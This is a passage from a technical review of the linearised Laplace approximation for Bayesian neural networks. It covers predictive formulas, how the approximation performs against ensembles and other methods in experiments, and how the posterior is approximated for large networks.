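The last term is never negative, so damping can only make the posterior narrower, sometimes drastically. With δ = 1, q = 100 and w = 0, the data give no information about the direction, so its variance should equal the prior variance of 1, but the damped variance is 1/101. Damping thus shrinks the variance along many of the directions that ruin the BNN predictive, by an amount nobody chose. Immer and colleagues show that damping is unnecessary, since separate eigendecompositions of Q and W allow the prior to be added exactly with negligible extra storage. Damping is also unreliable, since in their image experiments it fixed the BNN predictive for some convolutional networks but not for fully connected ones.

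Others shrink the posterior explicitly. *Practical Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks via Adaptive Optimisation Methods* (2018) describes tuning the prior variance and the data count N on a validation set, as if there were more observations than there are. This controls the underfitting but gives up the uncertainty that motivated the method. In the two-weight network, raising δ from 0.5 to 50 in the posterior, with its centre still at (1, 1), brings the mean of the BNN predictive back to 1.00 but reduces the variance to 0.04, when the exact value is 0.75. Roy and colleagues observed the same trade-off, with predictive uncertainty falling almost to zero at high prior precision.

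In the common case where only the last layer's weights are uncertain, the BNN and GLM predictives are identical, because the network is already linear in those weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) makes this last-layer version the default in the accompanying software library for Laplace approximations.

### Computing the predictions

Linearity also makes the GLM predictive easier to compute. With Σ for the posterior covariance, the linearised output is Gaussian with mean f(x, θ*) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, and for regression it remains only to add the noise:

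p_GLM(y | x) = N( f(x, θ*), J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ + σ² ).

The GLM predictive has the trained network's output as its mean, so it has the same squared error as the network and adds only an error bar.

In classification, the linearised network's output is still Gaussian, but the prediction is the average of a sigmoid or softmax over that Gaussian, which has no closed form. The general solution is to draw vectors of C scores from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and average the probabilities. With ten classes, each sample is ten numbers, however many weights the network has. The original network's outputs are not Gaussian, so we can't sample them this way. With a diagonal posterior, we can still sample the inputs to each layer's nonlinearity instead of the weights, but this doesn't work with a full or KFAC posterior.

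For two classes there is an accurate formula, the probit approximation. It replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative distribution function Φ of a standard normal variable,

sigmoid(f) ≈ Φ(λf), with λ² = π/8.

This value of λ gives both curves the same slope at zero, since the sigmoid has slope 1/4 there and Φ(λf) has slope λ/√(2π). Now let f have mean μ and variance v, and let Z be an independent standard normal variable. Then Φ(λf) is the probability that Z is less than λf, so its average over f is the probability that Z − λf is negative. That difference is Gaussian with mean −λμ and variance 1 + λ²v, and the probability is Φ(λμ/√(1 + λ²v)). Converting back to a sigmoid gives

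p(y = 1 | x) ≈ sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πv/8) ).

The formula scales down the trained network's score by an amount that depends on the score's uncertainty, an interpretation also given in *Laplace approximation*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes. For the earlier example of a 0.99 probability whose score has variance 16, it gives 0.85, the same as averaging the sigmoid. The scaling never changes the score's sign, and the exact average stays on the same side of 0.5 because the sigmoid is symmetric about its midpoint and the Gaussian about μ. In two-class problems, the GLM predictive built at θ* can therefore change the confidence of a prediction but not the predicted class. With three or more classes, the predicted class can change because the scores may have different variances.

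For several classes, the extended probit approximation divides each score μ_c by √(1 + πv_c/8), where v_c is the variance of that score, and applies the softmax to the results. Daxberger and colleagues use it as their default for classification. It ignores the covariances between scores, and it can be inaccurate even when the scores are independent. Suppose two classes have independent scores with means 1 and −1 and variance 4 each. The extended formula gives the first class a probability of 0.78. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which has mean 2 and variance 8, and the two-class formula gives 0.73 for that difference. Another option, the Laplace bridge, returns a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities instead of a single probability vector.

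### Splitting the variance

The GLM predictive also separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In regression, its variance is the sum of σ², the aleatoric part due to noise, and J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, the epistemic part due to uncertainty about the weights. At x = 1 in the two-weight network, these terms are 1 and 0.8.

For a binary target, let p = sigmoid(f_lin(x, θ)), which is random because θ is, and let p̄ be its average over the posterior. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has variance p̄ − p̄². Adding and subtracting E[p²] gives

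Var(y) = E[p(1 − p)] + E[(p − p̄)²].

The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew the weights, and Immer and colleagues take it as the aleatoric part. The second term, the epistemic part, is the variance of the predicted probability across weight settings. With C classes, the same steps give a sum of two C × C matrices, the average of diag(p) − ppᵀ and the covariance of the vector p.

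In the coin example, where θ has mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.57, the aleatoric part is 0.198 and the epistemic part is 0.013. Their sum, 0.211, equals the variance of a binary variable with mean p̄ = 0.70, unlike the sum from Khan and colleagues' Gaussian formula.

On the banana data, aleatoric uncertainty was large along the boundary between the classes and epistemic uncertainty was large away from the data. This required a posterior with full covariance. When Immer and colleagues ignored the correlations between weights, neither kind of uncertainty followed a meaningful pattern.

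Even with a good posterior, the aleatoric and epistemic parts are not independent. Suppose the linearised output at some input has mean 2. If its variance is 0, the aleatoric part is 0.105 and the epistemic part is 0. If its variance is 100, most weight settings give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The aleatoric part then falls to about 0.04 and the epistemic part rises to about 0.20, although only the uncertainty about the weights has changed. A low aleatoric value far from the data therefore does not mean that the targets there have little noise.

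## How the linearised predictions perform in experiments

In almost every experiment that compares the two, the GLM predictive beats the BNN predictive, usually by a wide margin. Its advantage over the trained network is smaller and depends on the dataset and the measure. In regression the trained network and the GLM predictive have the same mean, so they differ only on measures that take uncertainty into account.

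Most of the studies use the test negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p over the test examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed target. An example's loss is 0.11 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 if it gives 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Some papers report the log-likelihood without the minus sign, in which case higher is better.

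The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence (the probability assigned to the predicted class) and accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence. OOD-AUC is the usual measure of how well uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

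### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Foong and colleagues also ran variational inference on the sine-wave problem where linearised Laplace behaved like the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference. The mean-field approximation gave error bars about as wide in the gap between the two data clusters as at the data. A full-covariance Gaussian was more uncertain in the gap, but slightly too uncertain near the data. The reference used the same kind of network, with 50 tanh units, so the mean-field failure comes from the approximation, not the model.

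They also proved a result that explains part of this failure. Take a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, fix its input weights, and let the output weights Wᵢ and the bias b be independent:

f(x) = Σᵢ Wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b,

where each aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Independence removes every covariance, which leaves

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[Wᵢ] max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var[b].

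The function max(0, z)² is convex, and it stays convex when z is a linear function of x. The variance is a sum of such terms with non-negative coefficients, so it is also convex. Therefore, if the variance is 0.01 at x = −1 and at x = 1, it is at most 0.01 everywhere in between, whatever distribution each weight has.

A network with two hidden units shows why uncertainty in a gap between data points requires correlated parameters. Let f(x) = W₁ max(0, x) + W₂ max(0, −x) + b, where each parameter has variance 1. The outputs at −1, 0 and 1 are W₂ + b, b and W₁ + b. If the parameters are independent, the output variances are 2, 1 and 2, so the network is most certain at 0. If data fix the outputs at −1 and 1, W₁ and W₂ must fall by exactly as much as b rises. With each parameter's variance still 1, the output variances are then 0, 1 and 0.

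The proof does not cover networks whose input weights are also uncertain, but when Foong and colleagues trained one with mean-field inference, its variance on the one-dimensional data was still convex. Fixing the input weights and giving the output weights a full covariance restored the uncertainty in the gap. The theorem also applies to a last-layer Laplace approximation of such a network if its covariance is diagonal.

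Linearised Laplace has a different problem with rectified linear units. Its error bars jump where a unit switches on, because the Jacobian contains the unit's derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1 there. The Laplace results on real data therefore use only tanh networks.

### Regression with the middle third removed

The standard test for these methods is a set of nine small regression datasets from the UCI repository, with test points drawn at random. These points mostly lie close to training points, so Foong and colleagues designed a harder version, called gap splits. For each input dimension, they made one split by sorting the data along that dimension, testing on the middle third and training on the outer two thirds.

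Linearised Laplace and mean-field inference did about equally well on the gap splits of seven of the nine datasets, but their results differed on the other two, energy and naval. The table gives average test log-likelihoods (higher is better) for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
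| Mean-field variational inference | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

The log density of a Gaussian at a point z standard deviations from its mean is −log σ − z²/2 − 0.92. If σ stays the same, the fall of 266 in log density for MAP on naval means that typical errors grew from about 1 to about 23 predicted standard deviations. For linearised Laplace they grew to between 6 and 7, which is far better, but the error bars are still much too narrow.

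Full-covariance variational inference and sampled Laplace did best on the naval gap splits but poorly on the standard splits of the same dataset. Both were too uncertain everywhere, which happens to help when the test data are unlike the training data. The energy results are also noisy, with a standard error of 62 for MAP, so a few splits account for most of the average. Foong and colleagues concluded only that linearised Laplace was the one method that did well on the standard splits without failing catastrophically on the gap splits.

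### Small classification datasets

Immer and colleagues ran the corresponding test for classification in their 2021 paper. They used eight UCI datasets with between 214 and 6,435 examples, ten random splits of each, and networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units. For each method, they trained with ten prior precisions and kept the one with the best validation NLL. The table shows test NLL, where lower is better. The last column shows the GLM predictive with a posterior refined by variational inference in the GLM.

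| Dataset | MAP | BNN predictive | GLM predictive | GLM, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Cancer | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Glass | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 | 0.402 |
| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.335 |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.482 | 0.241 | 0.227 |

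The GLM predictive beats the BNN predictive on all eight datasets at every prior precision plotted. It is clearly better than MAP on the two smallest datasets (ionosphere and glass), about equal on most others, and much worse on digits.

On the two-class datasets, the BNN predictive classifies well but is too uncertain. On the Australian credit data it classified 88.7% of test examples correctly, compared with 88.4% for MAP, but its NLL was much higher. On digits it reached 92.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.478, which implies an average confidence of only about 45% if it was underconfident throughout.

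The GLM predictive has a milder form of the same problem on digits. Its accuracy was close to MAP's (96.4% against 97.4%), but its ECE was 0.141 against 0.016 because it was right far more often than its probabilities implied. This is probably because Laplace's method measures curvature at the MAP solution, which classifies nearly all the digits correctly and confidently. Λ is therefore tiny, about 0.007 in a two-class problem with a score of 5, and the posterior stays wide even though the likelihood would drop sharply if the score fell below zero.

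Variational inference averages Λ over the Gaussian instead. If the score has a standard deviation of 3, the average is about 0.04, six times as large, and the resulting posterior is narrower. This fits the results on digits, where refinement cut the NLL from 0.250 to 0.150 and the ECE from 0.141 to 0.054, and the finding by Immer and colleagues that the unrefined posterior was less confident than the refined one on the banana data. But the refined predictions were still worse than MAP on digits, and refinement made the predictions worse on ionosphere and glass.

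Ignoring the correlations between weights worsened predictions more than skipping refinement did. With a diagonal Laplace posterior, the GLM predictive's NLL rose to 0.409 on digits and from 0.428 to 0.618 on vehicle.

### Image classification

For larger networks, Immer and colleagues used three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. A full covariance over the weights was infeasible, so the BNN and GLM predictives used a KFAC posterior. The GP predictive, the function-space version of the same linearised model, used an exact covariance but conditioned on only 3,200 training images. The figures are means over five runs. The Fashion-MNIST network had convolutional and fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network was fully convolutional. The unfamiliar images were MNIST digits for Fashion-MNIST and photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10.

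| Dataset | Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | OOD-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MAP | 91.4 | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| | BNN predictive | 84.4 | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.945 |
| | BNN predictive, damped posterior | 91.2 | 0.265 | 0.024 | 0.947 |
| | GLM predictive | 92.3 | 0.244 | 0.012 | 0.955 |
| | GP predictive | 91.4 | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAP | 80.9 | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
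| | BNN predictive | 21.7 | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| | BNN predictive, damped posterior | 80.8 | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| | GLM predictive | 81.4 | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| | GP predictive | 81.0 | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10 the BNN predictive loses most of the trained network's performance. Its NLL is 2.11, and guessing all ten classes with equal probability would give 2.30. Its ECE of 0.095 is close to the GLM predictive's 0.084 only because its low confidence matches its low accuracy, so ECE means little without accuracy. This is an extreme case. On a second CIFAR-10 network, with two fully connected hidden layers after the convolutions, the BNN predictive reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for both MAP and the GLM predictive.

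On CIFAR-10, the GLM predictive is half a percentage point more accurate than MAP. The prior precision was chosen separately for each method, so the two results can come from networks trained with different weight decay. The gain may therefore not come from averaging over weights at all.

The two linearised models differ most in calibration on CIFAR-10, where the GLM predictive is worse than MAP and the GP predictive is about four times better. Immer and colleagues attribute this difference to the GP implicitly using the full covariance between weights, while the GLM's KFAC approximation ignores correlations between layers and replaces a sum of Kronecker products with a product of two sums. With a diagonal posterior, the GLM predictive's ECE on the same network was 0.348, so calibration improved with each step towards a full covariance, which is consistent with their explanation.

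The two methods also differed in how they set the prior precision. The GLM predictive used the same δ for weight decay in training and for the prior in the posterior. The GP used the best MAP network and then rescaled the prior precision by a separate factor, tuned on validation data, because conditioning on only M of the N examples leaves the variance too large. The natural factor is N/M, which is about 16 here. Only the GP could therefore adjust the width of its error bars without changing the network.

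The width of the posterior also seems to matter. On the second CIFAR-10 network, the BNN predictive with the damped, narrower KFAC posterior had an ECE of 0.012, about as good as the GP's 0.013. The experiment does not separate the effect of the covariance structure from that of the extra tuning.

The GLM predictive's clearest success is in detecting unfamiliar images. The uncertainty score was the entropy −Σ p log p of the predicted probabilities, which is largest when all classes are equally likely. With this score, the GLM predictive reached an OOD-AUC of 0.955 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.843 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.864 and 0.792 for MAP. The advantage depends on the architecture. On the second CIFAR-10 network, MAP and the GLM predictive tied at 0.809, and on a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network, the damped BNN predictive scored 0.949 against the GLM predictive's 0.907.

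### Comparison with ensembles and other Bayesian methods

Daxberger and colleagues made the broadest comparison of that period in 2021. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, and compared Laplace approximations with four alternatives:

- a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five independently trained networks;
- mean-field variational inference;
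- a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo;
- SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that an optimiser visits late in training.

Both Laplace methods treat only the last layer as uncertain, so neither tests linearising a whole network. The default uses a KFAC approximation of the GGN matrix. The variant that was most robust to changes in the data uses a full covariance built from the empirical Fisher matrix, the sum of outer products of the training gradients.

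The default had the lowest ECE of all the methods on ordinary test data, and it kept MAP's accuracy, unlike mean-field inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The empirical Fisher variant did best on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though its calibration on clean images was slightly worse. The table's results for unfamiliar images are averages over three sets: house numbers, photographs of scenes, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has different classes.

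| Method trained on CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images (%) | OOD-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | 76.0 | 92.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4 | 94.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8 | 88.7 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 69.4 | 90.6 |
| SWAG | 68.1 | 91.3 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0 | 92.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace, empirical Fisher | 55.7 | 92.4 |

Daxberger and colleagues emphasise that Laplace beat every Bayesian method except the ensemble. Their summary table leaves out MAP, but averaging their separate MAP results, as in the first row here, gives almost the same OOD-AUC as Laplace. On MNIST, default Laplace is slightly below MAP, at 96.2% against 96.5%. The last-layer posterior lowered the network's confidence on unfamiliar images without making them easier to tell apart from familiar ones.

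In these experiments, the main advantages of last-layer Laplace are therefore its calibration and speed. It took almost no longer than MAP, while the ensemble, mean-field inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took two to five times as long for both training and prediction.

They also compared many variants of the Laplace approximation. When they applied it to an already trained network, treating all the weights as uncertain usually gave worse results than treating only the last layer's weights that way, because of underfitting.

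The last group of experiments used WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data come from different hospitals, countries or groups of users than the training data. The five tasks used ranged from finding tumours in tissue images to classifying product reviews, and the pretrained networks included transformers. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than MAP. It was about as good as an ensemble and temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number fitted to validation data. Matching temperature scaling is a modest achievement, because it is much simpler than any posterior approximation.

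### Mixed results in Bayesian optimisation

Good error bars matter most when a program uses them to make decisions, as in Bayesian optimisation. This method looks for the minimum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It fits a surrogate model to the values seen so far, then uses the surrogate's mean and uncertainty to choose the next input. The surrogate is usually a GP with a kernel whose correlations decrease with distance.

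Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, replaced that GP with linearised Laplace on three problems. Two were standard test functions of two variables. The third was to reconstruct a particular MNIST digit by choosing all 784 pixels, using only the distance between each guess and the target. Every run started from 20 random points.

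Linearised Laplace performed at least as well as the GP on all three problems. On the digit problem, the GP did no better than random search, while linearised Laplace found a close match within a few iterations. A convolutional network gave much steadier results than a fully connected one.

Kristiadi and colleagues credit these gains to the accuracy of the underlying networks. This explanation favours the GP's mean function, which is the trained network, more than its kernel. They did not run the same networks without error bars, so the experiment does not show how much the linearised uncertainty contributed.

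They also describe a way the method can fail. Far from the data, the output of a network of rectified linear units along any ray is a linear function of the distance t, say at + c, and the standard deviation of the linearised model grows as st. If the program picks the input with the largest mean plus β standard deviations, it is maximising (a + βs)t + c along the ray. This grows without limit when a + βs is positive, so the next point is as far away as the search space allows. The usual GP avoids this because its mean and variance level off away from the data. Setting bounds on the inputs and starting from points spread evenly within them reduces the problem.

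Laplace methods did clearly worse than a plain network or an ensemble on the Neural Testbed, a collection of small artificial problems for testing joint predictions, the probabilities a model gives to several labels at once. On seven two-dimensional classification problems, the score was a normalised divergence from the true distribution, where 1 corresponds to guessing uniformly and lower is better. A plain network scored 0.39 and an ensemble 0.38. Last-layer Laplace scored 0.64, and a KFAC version over all weights, with the prior tuned during training, scored 0.57. All four had nearly the same accuracy, about 91.5%.

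The probit approximation used for these predictions may have contributed to the poor scores, because it gives each input its own probability and drops the correlations that the benchmark is meant to test. But other approximations gave similar results, and Kristiadi and colleagues had no explanation for the scores.

On four UCI regression datasets with training sets of 1 to 200 examples, however, they found that a single network with a last-layer Laplace approximation could outperform an ensemble of five on test negative log-likelihood. Versions that tuned the prior during training did best.

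### What recent comparisons call linearised Laplace

The name "linearised Laplace" covers methods with very different posteriors, and a result for one does not carry over to another.

| Experiment | Weights treated as uncertain | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Foong and colleagues, regression | all | full |
| Immer and colleagues, small datasets | all | full, with diagonal for comparison |
| Immer and colleagues, images | all | KFAC |
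| Daxberger and colleagues, default | last layer | KFAC |
| Kristiadi and colleagues, Neural Testbed, prior tuned after training | last layer | full |
| Kristiadi and colleagues, Neural Testbed, prior tuned during training | all | KFAC |

Recent work mostly evaluates the last-layer version. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg describe last-layer variants as the most practical form of the Laplace approximation and deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty quality. They list the full-network linearised version in their classification of methods but do not rate it separately.

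*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) includes two kinds of baseline, last-layer Laplace and one that covers all the weights with a low-rank covariance. The proposed method, TRL, finds the few weight directions in which the loss curves most, samples weights along only those directions, and uses validation data to scale the spread of the samples. It does this around several points on a low-loss path that starts at the trained weights. Unlike the GLM predictive, TRL then runs the original network with the sampled weights.

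On CIFAR-100, TRL had better NLL and calibration than either Laplace baseline. Its ECE averaged 0.013 over five trained networks, against 0.096 for MAP and 0.028 for temperature scaling. This is evidence that the original network can predict well with a Gaussian posterior if the posterior leaves out the many flat directions that ruin the BNN predictive. The baselines did not include a full-covariance linearised model, so these results do not show how TRL compares with one.

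Simpler methods still did better on some measures in the same experiments. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, David tested a version of TRL that samples only around the trained weights. It lowered the ECE in all ten evaluation splits but slightly worsened accuracy and NLL. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved lower ECE and NLL than this version of TRL.

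## Computing the posterior for large networks

The formula for the linearised model's posterior is short, but its matrices are too large to store for a network of ordinary size. For a network with ten million weights, the precision matrix in weight space, G + δI, has 10¹⁴ entries, which fill 400 terabytes in single precision. Inverting it would take around 10²¹ operations, or about twelve days on a machine that does 10¹⁵ a second. Immer and colleagues put the practical limit for a full covariance at about 10,000 weights.

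The Woodbury identity replaces this matrix with one over function values, which has a row for each output of each training example. With 500,000 rows, it fills one terabyte, and inverting it takes about 10¹⁷ operations. Computing its entries takes about twenty times as many, 2.5 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, because each entry is an inner product of two Jacobian rows of ten million numbers. Storing the Jacobians of all the examples would take 20 terabytes, at 400 megabytes per image.

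Whether the posterior takes less computation in weight space or function space depends on the problem. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 1,000 classes, so its function-space matrix would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ entries. For a network with 25 million weights, the weight-space matrix has about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries. Both are too large to compute with, so every practical method approximates the posterior.

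### Dropping correlations between weights

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of G, which takes one number per weight to store (40 megabytes in the example) and can be inverted by division. It is inaccurate when several weights have similar effects. Suppose that P weights all have gradient 1 at the only training example, and that Λ = 1. The exact variance of the output at that example is P/(P + δ), which is always below 1 because the example constrains the sum of the weights. The diagonal approximation gives P/(1 + δ), which grows with the number of weights. In the two-weight network, where P = 2 and δ = 0.5, the diagonal approximation gives 1.33 and the exact variance is 0.8.

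KFAC keeps the correlations within each layer. Consider a fully connected layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix U, and let B be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to Ua. Raising the weight in row i and column j of U changes output c at the rate B_ci a_j. For one example, the layer's block of the GGN matrix is therefore exactly

aaᵀ ⊗ BᵀΛB.

This Kronecker product is a block matrix in which each entry of aaᵀ multiplies a complete copy of BᵀΛB. A sum of such products over the training examples is not itself a Kronecker product, so KFAC replaces it with a product of sums:

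Σₙ aₙaₙᵀ ⊗ BₙᵀΛₙBₙ ≈ (1/N) (Σₙ aₙaₙᵀ) ⊗ (Σₙ BₙᵀΛₙBₙ) = Q ⊗ W.

Immer and colleagues call this step quite crude. For example, if both factors are 1 for one example and 4 for another, the true sum is 1·1 + 4·4 = 17, while the approximation is (1 + 4)(1 + 4)/2 = 12.5. But it saves a lot of storage. The block for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 10¹² entries, which take four terabytes, while the two factors together take eight megabytes. For a network of ten such layers, with ten million weights, KFAC stores the posterior in 80 megabytes.

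Adding the prior precision exactly takes one more step. Let M and R hold the eigenvectors of Q and W, and let D_Q and D_W hold their eigenvalues. Then

Q ⊗ W + δI = (M ⊗ R)(D_Q ⊗ D_W + δI)(M ⊗ R)ᵀ,

because M ⊗ R is orthogonal. The middle matrix is diagonal, with entries qw + δ. To multiply a vector by the inverse, one arranges it in the shape of U, rotates it with M and R, divides each entry by its qw + δ and rotates back. Changing δ later changes only these divisors, which makes it easy to try many prior precisions.

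KFAC also ignores all covariance between layers. With a single training example and a weak prior, the exact output variance is about 1/Λ. Each layer's block also gives a variance of about 1/Λ, and KFAC adds these together, so its variance for a network with L layers is about L times too large.

This may help explain a failure that Deng, Zhou and Zhu reported in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) without finding its cause. They applied the linearised Laplace approximation to pretrained residual networks for CIFAR-10 and tuned the prior precision. With KFAC over all the weights, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.467 for a 20-layer network and 0.579 for a 56-layer one, against about 0.04 for the trained networks alone. The diagonal version also failed, with ECEs of 0.404 and 0.480. The error grows with depth, as the argument implies. But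 KFAC worked much better on the convolutional network that Immer and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, which has nine convolutional blocks, so depth cannot be the whole explanation.

### Treating most weights as fixed

Another way to shrink the matrix is to put a posterior on a few weights and fix the rest at their trained values. The last layer is the usual choice. With 512 features and ten classes, it has 5,130 weights including biases, and their full covariance takes about 105 megabytes. The Jacobian takes almost no extra computation, because its entries are the features that the network already computes.

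The chosen weights need not be in the last layer. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) describes a scheme with four steps:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Choose a small subset S of the weights.
3. Compute a full-covariance linearised Laplace posterior over S.
4. Predict with the whole network, with S uncertain and all other weights fixed.

With 10,000 weights in S, the matrix takes 400 megabytes.

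Fixing some of the weights cannot increase the variance of the linearised output. Let g be the gradient of one output at some input, and let H = G + δI. The exact variance is gᵀH⁻¹g, which equals the maximum of 2gᵀw − wᵀHw over all vectors w. Fixing the weights outside S restricts this maximum to vectors w that are zero outside S, so it cannot increase.

In *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) prove a version of this for the variance averaged over inputs, in the large-data limit. They also show that the gap to the full posterior never grows as S expands. Last-layer Laplace is a special case, so for a given prior precision it understates the variance of the full linearised model. In practice, users tune the prior precision, which can hide the difference.

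Choosing the weights is harder. The 2020 scheme takes those with the smallest diagonal entries in the precision matrix, because they are the most uncertain on their own. Raha and colleagues show that this rule can be very bad. Suppose δ = 1, there are 100 examples with Λ = 1, and two weights have mean squared gradients of 0.0001 and 1. The rule prefers the first weight, whose variance is 0.99, to the second, whose variance is 0.0099. But the output barely depends on the first weight, which adds about 0.0001 to the output variance, while the second adds 0.0099, a hundred times as much.

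Their own rule, Gradient-Laplace, takes the k weights with the largest mean squared gradients. A refinement, Greedy-Laplace, starts with the top 2k weights by the same measure and picks from them one at a time, each time taking the one with the largest diagonal entry in the precision matrix. After each pick, it subtracts from the matrix what the picked weight accounts for, so near-duplicates of that weight rank lower.

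Under certain assumptions, Gradient-Laplace chooses the subset with the smallest error of any subset of size k with probability approaching 1 as the data grow, and the 2020 rule chooses the one with the largest. The main assumption is that weights differ only in their diagonal entries in the matrix of expected gradient products. Another is that √(k³ log P / N) tends to zero. For 65 weights of a network with 1.7 million, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this quantity is about 9. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use Gradient-Laplace but does not guarantee that it is best at practical sizes.

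The experiments are better evidence. Raha and colleagues compared each method's predictive standard deviation with that of the full linearised posterior, using a network of 98,801 weights that predicts a song's release year and a residual network of 1,730,129 weights for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. On both, the new rules came much closer to the full posterior than the older rule did. On the song data, they also matched or beat the last layer at similar subset sizes. The greedy version had a clear advantage only on larger residual networks.

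They also tested the variances on the wheel bandit, a decision problem with rare rewards, using a network of 11,001 weights. Contexts are points in a disc, and the best action gives a high reward only in a thin outer ring that covers 9.75% of the disc. With 100 or 500 weights treated as uncertain, the new rules lost much less reward than the older subset rules, and a network without uncertainty did poorly.

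### Summarising the training data

Function-space methods keep all the weights and reduce the number of training outputs. The simplest method uses a random subset of M examples. Immer and colleagues used M = 3,200 and treated the network's outputs as independent. In the running example, this gives ten 3,200 by 3,200 matrices, which take 0.4 gigabytes. Predictions still take a lot of computation, because each one needs inner products with the Jacobians of all 3,200 images. Storing those Jacobians would take 1.3 terabytes, so in practice one recomputes them.

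For a fixed prior, leaving out examples can only increase the posterior variance. But even with M = 50 examples, the GP predictive had better NLL and calibration than the trained network, and more examples usually improved it further. Fifty images can hardly reduce the prior variance over a whole dataset, so much of the gain at M = 50 probably comes from the prior kernel, whose scale Immer and colleagues set on validation data.

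Deng and colleagues replaced this subset with a Nyström approximation, which finds a few directions in weight space that account for most of the kernel. Their method, ELLA, works as follows:

1. Draw M random pairs of a training image and an output class, and compute the gradient of each chosen output with respect to all weights.
2. Form the M by M matrix of inner products between these gradients. Keep its K largest eigenvalues λₖ and their eigenvectors uₖ.
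3. Combine the gradients into K weight directions vₖ = Jᵀuₖ/√λₖ, where J contains the M gradients as rows. These directions have unit length and are orthogonal to one another.
4. For each training image, compute the C by K matrix φ(x) with columns J(x)vₖ. Forward-mode automatic differentiation gives each column in a single forward pass, without forming J(x).
5. Add up φ(x)ᵀΛφ(x) over the training images, add δI and invert the K by K result. The covariance of the outputs at x is φ(x) times this inverse times φ(x)ᵀ.

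With M = 2,000 and K = 20, ELLA stores 20 vectors the size of the network, or 800 megabytes for ten million weights, and each prediction takes 20 forward passes. These are the results on CIFAR-10 for residual networks of 20 and 56 layers:

| Method | NLL, 20 layers | ECE, 20 layers | NLL, 56 layers | ECE, 56 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network (MAP) | 0.282 | 0.039 | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| Mean-field variational fine-tuning | 0.231 | 0.016 | 0.188 | 0.016 |
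| Last-layer Laplace | 0.269 | 0.034 | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| ELLA | 0.233 | 0.009 | 0.187 | 0.007 |

ELLA had the best calibration, and its NLL was similar to that of variational fine-tuning, which needs further training. Accuracy was almost the same for all four methods.

Deng and colleagues proved that the error in ELLA's weight covariance is at most a term that shrinks as M grows, plus the prior variance 1/δ. The second term does not shrink because the Jacobian at a new input can be orthogonal to all K directions. In that case φ(x) is zero and ELLA gives the output no variance, whereas the exact model gives it the full prior variance. ELLA restricts the weights to a subspace, so its variance is never larger than the exact one, by the same argument as for subnetworks.

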